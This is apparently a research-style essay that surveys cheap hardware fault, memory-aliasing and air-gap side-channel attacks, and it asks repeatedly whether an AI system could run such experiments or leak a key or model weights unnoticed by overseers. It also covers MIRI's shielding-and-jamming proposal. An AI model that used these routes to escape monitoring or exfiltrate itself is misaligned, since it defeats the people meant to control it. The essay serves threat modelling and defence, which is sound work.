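While the experimenters were learning to control the heat, large numbers of errors often crashed the operating system and damaged files on the disk so badly that they had to reinstall the system. They got around this by running the system from a CD, which a real attacker could not do. An attacker might also have to heat the machine from outside, and in many desktop computers the processor would probably fail before the memory did.

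In *Can You Get Root With Only a Cigarette Lighter?*, Buchanan (2024) soldered a resistor and a wire to one of the 64 data lines of an old laptop's memory, and the wire acted as an antenna. The lighter was the kind that makes a spark by striking a crystal, which gives off a burst of electromagnetic interference. Clicking it nearby flipped a bit in whatever data was passing along that line.

Nobody can time a click to the nanosecond, so the attacking program made the timing matter less. It filled half of the memory with page tables, the records of memory permissions that Seaborn and Dullien's Rowhammer exploit also targeted, and kept the processor reading them. A click at a random moment was then likely to hit a useful read. A flipped bit had about an even chance of pointing the program to one of its own page tables, and from there it could take over the whole machine.

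Buchanan didn't measure the success rate carefully, but guessed about 50% with the laptop's screen off and closer to 20% with a graphical desktop running. Several earlier attempts had crashed the machine, which Buchanan had picked from a pile of junk laptops because losing it wouldn't matter much.

### Faults that still need a laser

Buchanan says fault injection equipment is expensive because it usually has to place a fault at exactly the right spot and moment. The attacks with the lamp and the lighter didn't need this precision because the attacker supplied the program and could arrange the memory so that most errors were useful. Most errors are also useful in an attack on RSA with the shortcut. A target is much harder to attack when few errors are useful and the attacker can't change its software.

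A chip may use a single stored bit to decide whether outsiders can read its memory. Skorobogatov and Anderson could unlock a number of designs by flipping that bit, but they had to hit one particular circuit. The best secure microcontrollers of the time spread the decision over several bits, so flipping one was not enough. They found their light source, a camera flash, hard to aim because its light is uneven and contains many wavelengths, and they recommended a suitable laser instead. The laboratory they were planning would have a modern probing station and a laser with several wavelengths.

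Shrinking transistors have made it harder to target a single memory cell with light. Skorobogatov and Anderson could focus their laser pointer to about one micrometre, and ordinary optics can't focus light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. In the most advanced processors, an SRAM cell covers roughly 0.02 square micrometres, so a one-micrometre spot would cover dozens of cells. Metal layers also block light from the front, so an attacker may have to use infrared light, which is harder to focus, through the back of the chip.

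Tracking purchases could therefore reveal preparations for the most precise attacks, but not for one with a lighter.

### Memory that answers to two addresses

A more recent group of attacks interferes with the processor's connection to memory rather than with the processor itself. They target *confidential computing*, in which a cloud customer's data stays encrypted in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. Intel's SGX does this for a single program, and AMD's SEV-SNP does it for a whole virtual machine. The processor also gives the customer an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running.

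Each memory module contains a small chip that reports the module's size to the computer. In BadRAM, an attack from 2024, the attacker changes this information so that the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses lead to memory cells that already have an address, and the attacker can use this second address, or alias, to get around the rules that protect the first. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, put the total cost at about $10. The attack, which needs access to the memory module only once, broke AMD's attestation.

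Intel and AMD responded with software that checks for aliases when the computer starts up. Battering RAM, published in 2025 by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, evades this check with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the memory module and its slot. The board behaves normally during startup, then creates the aliases by holding two of the address lines at a fixed voltage. The check's result was correct at startup but later became false, as with the sandbox that Rowhammer defeated.

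The board costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. It let the attacker read and write memory protected by SGX and forge attestations on AMD's system (Keysight, 2025). WireTap, an attack from the same period that only observes the encrypted traffic, needed about $1,000 of equipment. Both attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, which extended the observation of memory traffic to DDR5. TEE.fail takes three minutes, but the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel.

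Such access is useful to an attacker despite encryption because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, these systems always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way until the key changes. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, or put back an old encrypted value that the processor will accept as current. An earlier consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks. De Meulemeester and Wilke list strong cryptography of this kind among the principled solutions, and note that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it. Fixing the problem now would require changing the processor's encryption hardware.

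The designers knew about this omission. Full protection uses memory and reduces speed, and they presumably judged that few attackers would be able to tamper with a server's memory bus. The interposer's low price makes that judgement look doubtful, at least for attackers who own the server. The board is cheap partly because it changes a connection and leaves it changed, so it doesn't have to act at a precise moment in a calculation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection does, and that some need only software.

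### Faults caused by software

Plundervolt shows that software alone can cause voltage faults too. Processors let software adjust their supply voltage, mostly to save power and reduce heat. In December 2019, researchers from Birmingham, Graz and Leuven announced that they had used this control on Intel processors to attack programs protected by SGX. They lowered the voltage until it was slightly too low for the clock speed. Some multiplications then gave wrong results, while the rest of the processor kept working.

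The researchers needed only one faulty RSA signature from a protected program to recover its key, using the greatest common divisor described above. They also recovered AES keys from faulty encryptions. The attacker needed full control of the operating system, but SGX is meant to protect programs even from an attacker with that control.

The attack required no measuring equipment and no access to the inside of the computer. The attacker did have to test each processor to find a voltage low enough to cause errors but not so low that the machine crashed, because the voltage at which errors begin varies even between processors of the same model. These tests might have shown up in a log of voltage settings, but a low setting would not have looked suspicious on its own, because many laptop owners lower the voltage for ordinary reasons, such as longer battery life.

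Intel responded with an update that disables the voltage control on machines that use SGX, and customers can now check through attestation whether a machine has the control disabled. This blocks the attack from software, but the processor still faults at low voltage, and anyone who can reach its power supply can still lower the voltage.

Memory aliasing can now be done in software too. Researchers at Birmingham and Durham found that, on several consumer memory modules, a program can rewrite the information that BadRAM changed by hand. This was enough for their attack, Download More RAM, to bypass the strongest isolation in Windows 11. Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* that earlier attacks of this kind needed a screwdriver, while this one needs only a script.

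The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* advises users to turn on Secure Boot, which restricts what software can run while the computer starts. Corsair, a maker of memory modules, has released a tool that makes the information on its modules read-only.

*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on processors designed by Arm, a program with no access to the operating system's kernel can exploit memory aliases to take over both the kernel and a protected area called TrustZone. The paper's countermeasure, a check for aliases, adds about a second to start-up time.

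### When access is a real obstacle

The cheap parts in these experiments cost so little that price is no protection. What limits most of the attacks is access.

| Experiment | Cheap part | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera flash (2002) | $30 flash | Opened chip under a microscope |
| Lamp (2003) | 50-watt bulb | Opened PC, and a program running on it |
| Plundervolt (2019) | None | Full control of the operating system |
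| Lighter (2024) | Lighter, resistor and wire | Soldering to the memory, and a program running on the laptop |
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 of parts | The memory module, once |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Board for under €50 | The server's motherboard |
| Download More RAM (2026) | None | Software, and a module that allows the change |

A coarse model could track someone opening a server or soldering to its memory, just as it could track the theft of a YubiKey, and an AI system would have to get a person or a robot to do the work. Intel points out that WireTap and Battering RAM both assume an adversary with direct access to the hardware, and *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in closely guarded data centres are better protected for that reason. This is good evidence that an operator could notice many fault attacks, provided the operator isn't the attacker.

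With confidential computing, the operator may well be the attacker. Customers pay for it so that they don't have to trust the company that owns the building, and nobody there will report the company's own technicians. Dalrymple's rule-enforcing chips would face the same problem, because their owners have unlimited time to work on them unobserved.

Guarding the data centre may also be too late, because BadRAM requires access to the memory module only once, and someone could tamper with it in a warehouse before delivery. A model would then have to include the module's whole history, or the computer would have to check for aliases itself. This check takes little work, but Battering RAM shows that checking at start-up isn't enough if someone can add hardware.

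Failed attempts are easier to notice than the finished attack because they crash machines, corrupt disks and sometimes destroy chips. (Skorobogatov and Anderson warn that strong light can permanently damage a chip by causing a short circuit.) But attackers can make these attempts far from the eventual target, on a junk laptop or a PC built from surplus parts, as they can with profiling in power analysis.

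The software attacks don't require access to the building. An AI system on an unpatched machine would have had everything it needed to run Plundervolt if it had administrator rights, but not if it was confined to an ordinary program. A model that recorded who holds those rights would be more likely to stop such an experiment than one that tracked equipment.

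## Electromagnetic and acoustic signals across an air gap

An eavesdropper outside the room doesn't have to open a computer or solder anything to it, so the need for physical access, which limits most fault attacks, may be less of an obstacle. Every working computer unintentionally emits electromagnetic radiation and sound, which an eavesdropper can use as a side channel. A covert channel, in which software makes the machine emit these signals on purpose, requires the attacker to compromise the machine first, as *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) notes.

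### A spike on an oscilloscope

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed by chance that each step of the machine produced a spike on an oscilloscope at the far end of the room. The spikes revealed the message. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave this problem the code name TEMPEST. The story comes from the NSA article *TEMPEST*, later declassified, which Schneier (2009) dates to the summer of 1972 in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*.

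The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded the signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell Labs then built a shielded and filtered version of the machine. The Signal Corps rejected it because the casing trapped heat and made the machine hard to maintain and operate. Commanders received a warning instead, with advice to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. Such a zone extends only 50 feet from its middle, so it would not have stopped the engineers on Varick Street.

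After the war most of the people involved returned to civilian life, and their files did not survive. The CIA rediscovered the effect in 1951, on the same type of machine, and reported reading messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The next rule required stations to maintain a zone of 200 feet in every direction, or to run at least ten teletypewriters at once to confuse a listener. According to the NSA article, 200 feet was an arbitrary figure, the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain.

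The researcher who made the original discovery wasn't looking for a leak and didn't need to buy anything special, since an oscilloscope is ordinary equipment in an electronics laboratory. A coarse model would therefore have shown only a routine test.

### Screens that met the interference limits

Outside the military, people long believed that only professionals with sophisticated equipment could eavesdrop on video displays through their electromagnetic radiation. In 1985 van Eck, who worked in a laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that a television set was enough.

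Computer screens of the time drew their pictures line by line with an electron beam. The video signal controlling the beam reached several hundred volts, much more than other signals in the terminal, and its radiation closely resembled a television broadcast. A nearby television could therefore show the same picture if it also received timing signals marking the start of each line and frame. Van Eck supplied these with about $15 of extra parts, which an amateur could design and build within a few days.

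With this equipment the picture was clear from about 50 metres away, or 10 metres if the terminal had a metal case. Van Eck estimates that the range could reach about one kilometre with a better antenna and more favourable frequencies. In February 1985 the team drove a van with a ten-metre mast through London for a BBC programme and picked up data from screens inside buildings. They worked in daylight with many people watching, and nobody asked what they were doing.

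None of the terminals exceeded the proposed legal limits for radio interference. The limits were meant to protect radio and television reception, so an inspector could measure the field around a terminal, find it acceptable, and miss that a stranger could read the screen. A coarse model that includes electromagnetic fields could fail in the same way, by judging them against a threshold set for a different harm.

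The Dutch radio authority had already received complaints from people whose television sets were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* reports that some flat screens leak at least as much as older cathode-ray tubes. Reading text from a modern high-resolution screen takes special digital signal processing, which amateurs can now afford.

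### Keys from a faint whine

A screen is an easy target because it repeats the same picture dozens of times a second. A secret key never appears on the screen, but Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) extracted RSA keys from the sound of laptops. They did so even though the processor handles a key in steps far too fast for a microphone to separate.

The sound comes from the circuit that keeps the processor's voltage steady. When the processor's power draw changes, the currents in this circuit change, and its coils and capacitors vibrate slightly. People can sometimes hear this as a faint, high-pitched whine. A whole RSA decryption lasts many milliseconds, which is long enough for its sound to have a recognisable pitch.

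Genkin and colleagues amplified the difference with specially chosen messages, each of which made the sound of the decryption depend on one bit of the key. In one example, a strong tone appeared at 35.2 kilohertz if the bit was 0 and at 38.1 kilohertz if it was 1. The attacker worked through the bits in order, and recovering a complete 4,096-bit key took up to an hour. The target was GnuPG, which many people used to encrypt email. Some email programs passed incoming messages to GnuPG automatically, so the attacker could start each decryption by sending an email.

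An ordinary mobile phone could record the sound from 30 centimetres away, and a sensitive parabolic microphone could record it from more than four metres. In the group's first results, presented in 2004, the range was only 20 centimetres with the computer's case open, and the group had not extracted a full key. The group took nine years to turn a known leak into an attack that worked across a room. As with EUCLEAK, the preparation took far longer than the attack, but the researchers could do all of it on their own laptops.

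In 2015 Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues extracted keys in a few seconds by measuring radio waves instead of sound (*Stealing Keys from PCs using a Radio*). Earlier versions of the attack took about an hour with cheap equipment or a few seconds with expensive equipment. According to LEISec, the researchers' laboratory, the useful signal was near 1.7 megahertz, at the edge of the AM radio band. They could pick it up with a USB radio receiver or a consumer AM radio plugged into a phone. Amplifiers costing $175 extended the range to 50 centimetres. A portable version ran for several hours on four AA batteries and was small enough to hide in pita bread.

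A model that tracked purchases would be unlikely to pick out these parts. The emails are probably a better clue, because an hour of odd encrypted messages might show up in a mail log. The receiver may also already be in the room. Genkin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could break into the victim's phone and wait until the victim puts it down beside the laptop, or use a web page with permission to use the laptop's microphone. In the second case the laptop would record itself, much as Intel's processors measured their own power.

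GnuPG's developers fixed both weaknesses by changing the calculation so that its rough pattern no longer depends on the input. They didn't need a detailed model of coils or radio waves to write the fix, but somebody had to know about the leak first. Genkin and colleagues write that the abstractions of computer science, "productive as they are, blind us to those phenomena".

### Software that transmits on purpose

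An attacker's program can make a computer emit a much clearer signal than it emits by accident. Part of the energy in the field around a changing current travels away as a radio wave. Wires radiate best when their length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength. The wires between processor and memory are several centimetres long, and a common type of DDR4 memory radiates at around 2.4 gigahertz, a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres. Busy memory radiates more than idle memory, so a program can send a 1 by accessing memory and a 0 by pausing.

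Software can send signals across an air gap as sound. It can often change a fan's speed, which changes the fan's pitch, and it can use speakers to play tones too high for people to hear. Some secure sites remove the speakers for that reason, but Guri (2025), in *PIXHELL*, made a screen produce sound instead. Changing the picture changes the voltage on the capacitors inside the screen, which makes them expand and contract slightly and vibrate against the circuit board. With a suitable picture, the vibration produces a weak tone.

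Mordechai Guri, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, has published many of these channels. His *AIR-FI* (2020) used the radiation that memory emits in the Wi-Fi band. A software-defined radio, which digitises radio signals for a computer to process, received 100 bits a second. The range was about one to two metres on three of the four test machines and eight metres on the fourth. An ordinary Wi-Fi adapter could also receive the signal, but at only 1 to 16 bits a second, and the attacker has to control the receiving device to read the adapter's raw radio measurements.

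*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) reports transmission at 1,000 bits a second to a software-defined radio three metres away, and at 100 bits a second at seven metres. Both experiments also worked from inside a virtual machine, so the isolation cloud companies rely on did not block the signal.

The table below gives the time to send a 4,096-bit key and 100 gigabytes at several published speeds. The speed for BitWhisper, an earlier channel by Guri and colleagues, comes from *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026). The BitJabber speed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). *MAGNETO* (2018) uses the processor's magnetic field.

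| Channel | What carries the signal | Receiver | Bits per second | 4,096-bit key | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper | Heat | Adjacent computer | 0.002 | 3 weeks | 11 million years |
| SPECTER | USB power | Someone watching a USB mouse | 1 | 68 minutes | 25,000 years |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic field | Phone within 3 cm | 5 | 14 minutes | 5,000 years |
| AIR-FI | Radio waves from memory | Wi-Fi adapter, about 2 m | 10 | 7 minutes | 2,500 years |
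| RAMBO, slow | Radio waves from memory | Software-defined radio, 7 m | 100 | 41 seconds | 250 years |
| RAMBO, fast | Radio waves from memory | Software-defined radio, 3 m | 1,000 | 4 seconds | 25 years |
| BitJabber | Radio waves from memory | Radio receiver behind 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 0.04 seconds | 3 months |

RAMBO's figure of four seconds to send a 4,096-bit key is a little low at the full range of three metres, where 2% to 4% of the bits arrived wrong, or 82 to 164 errors per key. At the higher error rate, correcting them would add at least a third to the transmission time. There were no errors at two metres or less.

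The 25-year figure reflects RAMBO's speed, not a physical limit. BitJabber also uses ordinary memory, and at the speed it reached through a concrete wall, sending the same 100 gigabytes would take three months. At point-blank range it reached 300,000 bits a second, which would take a month. Low speed alone is therefore not reliable protection for large files, although people have much more time to notice a transmission that runs for months.

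BitJabber also matters because it comes from a different research group. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists it alongside EMLoRa, another radio channel from outside Guri's laboratory. *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) describes acoustic experiments by other researchers. Hanspach sent 20 bits a second between laptops 19 metres apart in 2013, and Deshotels reached phones up to 30 metres away. These experiments make it very likely that computers can signal by radio and sound, but they can't confirm Guri's exact ranges and error rates because they don't repeat RAMBO or AIR-FI.

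SPECTER is less impressive but probably more representative of results on machines that the researchers didn't choose for their strong signals. Choi and colleagues in South Korea switched a USB device's power state on and off, and read the bits from a phone's charging status or from a mouse that stopped and started. They received nothing on some combinations of computer and device. When they tried radio reception, the antenna had to touch the cable.

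### A compromised machine and a receiver nearby

The usual objection to covert channels is that the attacker needs malware on the isolated computer and a receiver close to it. An attacker who can install malware there could often get the data out more easily. Guri's RAMBO paper lists more than a dozen malware families that targeted isolated networks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Malware often gets in on an infected USB drive, and the same drive can carry stolen data out at many millions of bits a second.

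This objection is strong for ordinary espionage, but half of it doesn't apply if the concern is an AI system that already runs on the isolated computer. Some of the channels also need few privileges. A program can keep memory busy without administrator rights, although SPECTER needs them, and AIR-FI had to change the memory's clock speed on two of its four machines.

The receiver remains an obstacle. Phones are the most plausible receivers because people carry them everywhere, and *SmartAttack* (2025) extends the idea to smartwatches. But a phone receives far less than a laboratory radio. MAGNETO's phone had to be within three centimetres of the computer to receive 5 bits a second without errors. At 12.5 centimetres, the error rate was 10% even at 0.2 bits a second. The phone also has to run the attacker's software, so the attacker must compromise two devices.

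A covert channel is also a harder experiment than Rowhammer for a program working alone. The program can read the bits it flips by hammering memory, but it usually can't tell whether anyone has received a signal it transmits. Somebody has to operate the receiver, compare the received message with the original, and adjust the settings. An isolated AI could use a channel that people had already tested on similar hardware, but it could hardly develop a new one without help. A computer with a microphone is an exception, because a program running on it could listen to the sounds the computer makes.

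### What shielding, distance and noise achieve

Shielding, distance and noise all make the signal weaker compared with the noise around it. MIRI uses a standard result, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, to work out how much information can still get through:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

Here $C$ is the highest rate, in bits per second, that any encoding can achieve, $B$ is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. Engineers usually give the SNR in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

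While the signal is much stronger than the noise, moving the receiver farther away lowers the possible data rate only slowly. In the RAMBO tests, moving it from half a metre to seven metres reduced the average signal-to-noise ratio from 38 to 8 decibels, a factor of a thousand. The highest possible rate in a given band falls only to about a quarter, because it depends on the logarithm of that ratio. Once the signal is weaker than the noise, the rate falls roughly in proportion to signal power, so further weakening is much more effective at limiting the leak.

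A metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, can weaken the signal to well below that point. Suppose a transmission uses a band 1,000 hertz wide and reaches the receiver at 30 decibels, RAMBO's average at one metre. The theorem then allows about 10,000 bits a second. MIRI reports that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. Inside such an enclosure, the same transmission could carry at most one bit every two hours, and a 4,096-bit key would take about 11 months.

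That figure holds only for the signals the enclosure blocks. The enclosures in MIRI's example achieve it at least between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through metal, and *ODINI* (2018) uses them to get information out of a Faraday cage, although their low frequency limits how much data they can carry. Sound gets out through the ventilation holes. Genkin and colleagues recorded it through a double metal mesh meant to stop radio waves, but a piece of cardboard over the mesh eliminated the signal.

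Incidental background noise is a weak defence. Van Eck found that a room full of terminals doesn't hide any one of them, because each radiates most strongly at its own frequencies. This casts doubt on the old rule about ten teletypewriters. Fan noise rarely hides a laptop's whine either, because most fan noise is at lower frequencies that an attacker can filter out. Running heavy calculations on six or eight processor cores weakened the AIR-FI signal to between 3 and 5 decibels, but this uses computing power that the owner presumably wants for other work.

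MIRI's study considers an international agreement on AI under which inspectors monitor a data centre's network cables and need to know that the owner isn't sending data by another route. The inspectors would shield groups of server racks with metal enclosures and run radio jammers inside. The owner can't predict the noise, but the inspectors generate it, so they can subtract it from their own sensors' readings and look for a hidden signal in what remains. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the hidden signal has to be about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, or less than a millionth of its power.

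Unannounced inspections would look for concealed transmitters and optical fibres. Inspectors need to catch the owner in only one violation, so their job is easier than the defender's in ordinary computer security. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computing cluster, whereas van Eck expected protection to double or triple the price of a terminal. The share is smaller for a cluster because AI servers cost so much more than sheet metal and jammers. MIRI's estimate comes from three weeks of research, not from a working installation, so the real cost may well be higher.

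The plan is affordable partly because it allows a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but copying a 4,096-bit key would take less than a second. The result of a hardware experiment can be even smaller. For example, the position of one weak cell in a 16-gigabyte memory module fits into 37 bits.

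## How representative the published attacks are

Most of the evidence so far comes from published attacks, and researchers rarely publish the ones that fail. The cheap attacks that succeeded are enough to show that such experiments are possible, but we can't tell from them how often the experiments would work on a computer that wasn't chosen for the purpose, or how much effort went into each attack before the published version.

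### Which attacks reach print

Researchers do occasionally report failed attacks. *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845* describes how Ambre Iooss, a security researcher, tried to make this Qualcomm processor, found in phones and robots, run software without a valid signature. Iooss went from analysis through simulation to the real chip, and did not succeed. Presumably many other attempts failed without anyone giving a talk about them. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate for fault attacks.

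*Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* reviews 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks, which contain 48 experiments. One of its four authors, Daniel Gruss, has co-written papers on several well-known Rowhammer attacks, so the criticism comes from inside the field. The review finds six problems. Samples are small, some papers overestimate what an attacker can do, and some assume unrealistic situations. Results are hard to compare between papers and may depend on the age and wear of the memory. The usual measures of an attack's performance also aren't the best ones.

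Wear is the least obvious of these. A module that a laboratory has hammered for months may not behave like a new one, so the review recommends that researchers document wear and check that modules are sound before they start. It also recommends that they repeat one another's experiments more often and separate attacks that work in real-world conditions from theoretical ones. It describes a "stark discrepancy" between the attention Rowhammer gets and the lack of any known attack outside academia.

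How much these problems matter depends on the claim. A single vulnerable module refutes the assumption that reading memory changes nothing. But the claim that an AI could exploit Rowhammer on whatever computer it runs on depends on how common vulnerable computers are, and a handful of modules in a laboratory is a poor basis for estimating this.

The published attacks can also make memory look safer than it is. In *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?*, Cojocar, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested three classes of servers from a major cloud provider and found that none of the instruction sequences from earlier attacks put the memory under worst-case conditions. A server that survives a published attack may therefore still fail against a better one, as happened with the recent Intel processors in *ρHammer*.

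### Rowhammer on 822 computers

In the FlippyRAM study, Heckel and colleagues tried to measure how common Rowhammer is outside the laboratory. They put public Rowhammer tools on a bootable USB stick that non-experts could use, gave out around 3,000 sticks at conferences and universities, and also offered the software online. Between 30 December 2024 and 30 June 2025, participants uploaded 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

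Most Rowhammer programs need to know which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, and manufacturers don't document this. The test software therefore first runs up to five tools that try to work out the layout by measuring how long reads take. It then runs up to seven hammering tools and checks for changed bits.

The first stage failed in 553 of the 1,006 datasets (55%). The second stage produced bit flips in 126 datasets (12.5%), which came from 93 computers (11.3% of the computers).

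Some tests continued after the first stage failed, because two of the hammering tools pick addresses at random and need no layout. The paper gets a rate of 27.8% by dividing the 126 datasets with flips by the 453 in which the first stage worked. But its breakdown by processor implies that about 29 of the 126 had flips without a known layout. Excluding those leaves about 97 of 453, or 21%, which is a fairer estimate of how often hammering works once the layout is known.

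| Part of the computer | Datasets | Share with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 memory | 302 | 27.2% |
| DDR4 memory | 502 | 8.8% |
| DDR5 memory | 83 | 0% |
| Intel processor | 777 | 15.8% |
| AMD processor | 224 | 1.3% |

Some of these differences come from the tools, not the memory. Heckel and colleagues needed more than two months to integrate and test the software, and couldn't add ZenHammer in that time, which works well on AMD processors and had already flipped bits in a DDR5 module. The Phoenix attack on DDR5 became public only after the study ended. The DDR5 result therefore mostly shows that the USB stick contained no tool that could attack DDR5.

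The results by manufacturer are similarly hard to interpret. About 32% of Samsung's modules counted as vulnerable but only 2.4% of Micron's, a gap that earlier studies had not found. Micron's hidden defence may be better, or, as Heckel and colleagues suggest, researchers may have unintentionally designed their attacks around other manufacturers' defences.

Flips also appeared more often in longer tests, rising from 4.7% of the three-hour tests to 10.6% of the eight-hour tests and 30.7% of the 60-hour tests. Time doesn't fully explain the trend, because the shortest tests skipped some of the layout tools, and the 60-hour group included the computer rooms of the researchers' own institution, whose computers all used DDR4 of the same speed. But one computer needed more than ten hours of hammering before its first flip, so short tests miss some vulnerable machines.

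Heckel and colleagues conclude that fully automated attacks work on a smaller share of computers than most laboratory results suggested. Kim and colleagues had found errors in 85% of their modules, Seaborn and Dullien in 52% of their laptops, and Jattke and colleagues, using Blacksmith, in all 40 of their DDR4 modules, though one earlier study of 33 modules found only 18% vulnerable. Heckel and colleagues also write that using Rowhammer in the real world remains challenging. Yet they consider a share of 12.5% enough to interest real attackers, treat it as a low estimate, and think better techniques might raise it to between 20% and 40%. They see unreliable tools, rather than a lack of vulnerable memory, as the main obstacle.

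An attack takes more than a bit flip, though. Every tool that worked well on DDR4 needed memory in one-gigabyte blocks, which usually requires elevated privileges. FlippyRAM could get these blocks because it had booted the computer itself. Heckel and colleagues say that turning their software into a real attack would require serious engineering. The share of computers vulnerable to an AI confined to an ordinary program would probably be lower than 12.5% with these tools, but it could well be higher with better ones.

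An experimenter who can try several computers doesn't need a high share. If 11.3% of computers are vulnerable, the chance of finding at least one among 20 unrelated computers is

$$1 - (1 - 0.113)^{20} \approx 91\%$$

In a data centre full of similar servers, most might be vulnerable or none might be. The participants in FlippyRAM were volunteers, many of them students and security researchers, so their computers are a weak guide to the servers that run AI systems.

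### The work behind a short attack

FlippyRAM shows what happens when somebody runs the finished tools, but those tools took many people years to develop. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (Olgun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at ETH Zurich where much of the underlying research happened. In 2011 the group found no test equipment that could measure how long modern memory cells keep their charge, so they spent more than a year building their own. The laboratory now has over 100 test setups, the product of almost two decades of research.

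Each setup keeps its own memory chips, because swapping modules by hand is slow and eventually ruins the sockets. Researchers submit an experiment to a scheduling program, which sends it to a free setup with the right kind of chip. Google, Huawei, Intel and Microsoft are among the group's funders.

The equipment has led to several discoveries besides Rowhammer. In 2014, Kim and colleagues saw no errors from a row that stayed open while they read from it. In 2023, researchers using the same family of equipment found RowPress, in which a row that stays open for a very long time can flip bits in neighbouring rows after as little as one activation. ColumnDisturb, published in 2025, can affect thousands of rows along a column instead of only the nearest few. Both effects occur under standard operating conditions, but researchers had missed them during a decade of intense work on closely related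 effects.

Some discoveries came from breaking the timing rules for memory. If a controller sends commands much closer together than the specification allows, some ordinary chips open several rows at once. Researchers have used this to make unmodified memory copy rows, generate random numbers and carry out logical operations. None of these abilities is in the chips' specifications, which shows how much behaviour a description can leave out even when nothing has gone wrong.

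Individual attacks need their own preparation. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on DDR4 servers with error-correcting memory. The team's preparation included testing 30 modules on FPGA boards, recording signals with a logic analyser, and working out how the error correction behaved. They also had to characterise each module individually.

This supports the view that a short attack takes a lot of work to develop. A coarse model could easily track a laboratory with a hundred test setups and corporate funding, but it would give no reason to object to the work, because the laboratory exists to improve computer memory and publishing flaws is part of that.

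A new attacker would not have to repeat all the work behind a published attack. Anyone can read about the effect, and the designs for much of the equipment are also public. Olgun and colleagues released the designs and software of their test system, teach undergraduates to use it, and put lectures from the course on YouTube. A new attacker would still have to buy the boards and learn to run them, but could skip most of the year it took to invent the system.

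Papers rarely list dead ends, so a reader may waste time on some of the same ones. Even with a good description, NCC Group only partly reproduced EUCLEAK in two weeks.

An attacker still has to find the weak cells in a particular module, but FlippyRAM automated this too. Its participants didn't need to understand Rowhammer, yet its tools, collected from a decade of research, flipped bits on about one computer in nine, often within an hour or two of being started. On many of the others, the tools crashed, ran out of time or used a wrong setting. A patient expert could probably have fixed some of those failures, so an AI system's chance of success depends heavily on whether it can do the same.

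### AI systems running the experiments

Several studies from 2026 use very different kinds of software to choose the next experiment. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for voltage faults. The experimenter has to choose how far to lower the voltage, when, and for how long. Most combinations do nothing or crash the chip, and the few useful ones differ between targets.

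Older search methods often record only whether an attempt succeeded. GlitchLab distinguishes five outcomes, including a normal run, a crash and a fault of the wrong kind, so failed attempts can guide the search before the first success. If a dip in voltage changes nothing, it may be too weak or come at the wrong moment, while a crash suggests that it is too strong. Useful settings tend to lie between those that change nothing and those that cause a crash.

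The platform uses two established learning methods, neither of them a language model. Hossain and colleagues tested both on three boards of the same model, without an earlier map of the settings that cause faults. Both methods found a suitable fault in every test. In attacks on an encryption program and a loop, they needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts and 26 to 1,237 times less time than standard optimisation methods. In an attack on a password check, the standard methods found nothing in 5,000 attempts. The faults were enough to recover an encryption key, make the board accept a wrong password and end a loop early.

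The authors work for Keysight, which sells the platform, and three boards of one model are a small sample. People also had to connect the equipment to the board and find a way to disturb its power supply before the search could begin. But many of the failed attempts in fault injection happen during the search. If software can cut them by a factor of ten or more, an attacker needs less preparation and leaves less for anyone to notice.

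*AI go Beep Boop!* (Laurie, 2026) reports a larger improvement. Adam Laurie, a well-known hardware hacker, had spent six weeks on automated attempts to cause a fault in a chip, without success. After a conversation with ChatGPT, causing the fault took seven minutes. Laurie then built a system in which an AI directs the hardware through a Raspberry Pi Pico, a $7 circuit board. This is one success, reported by an expert who already had a working test setup. People are much less likely to give conference talks about cases where an AI's advice didn't help.

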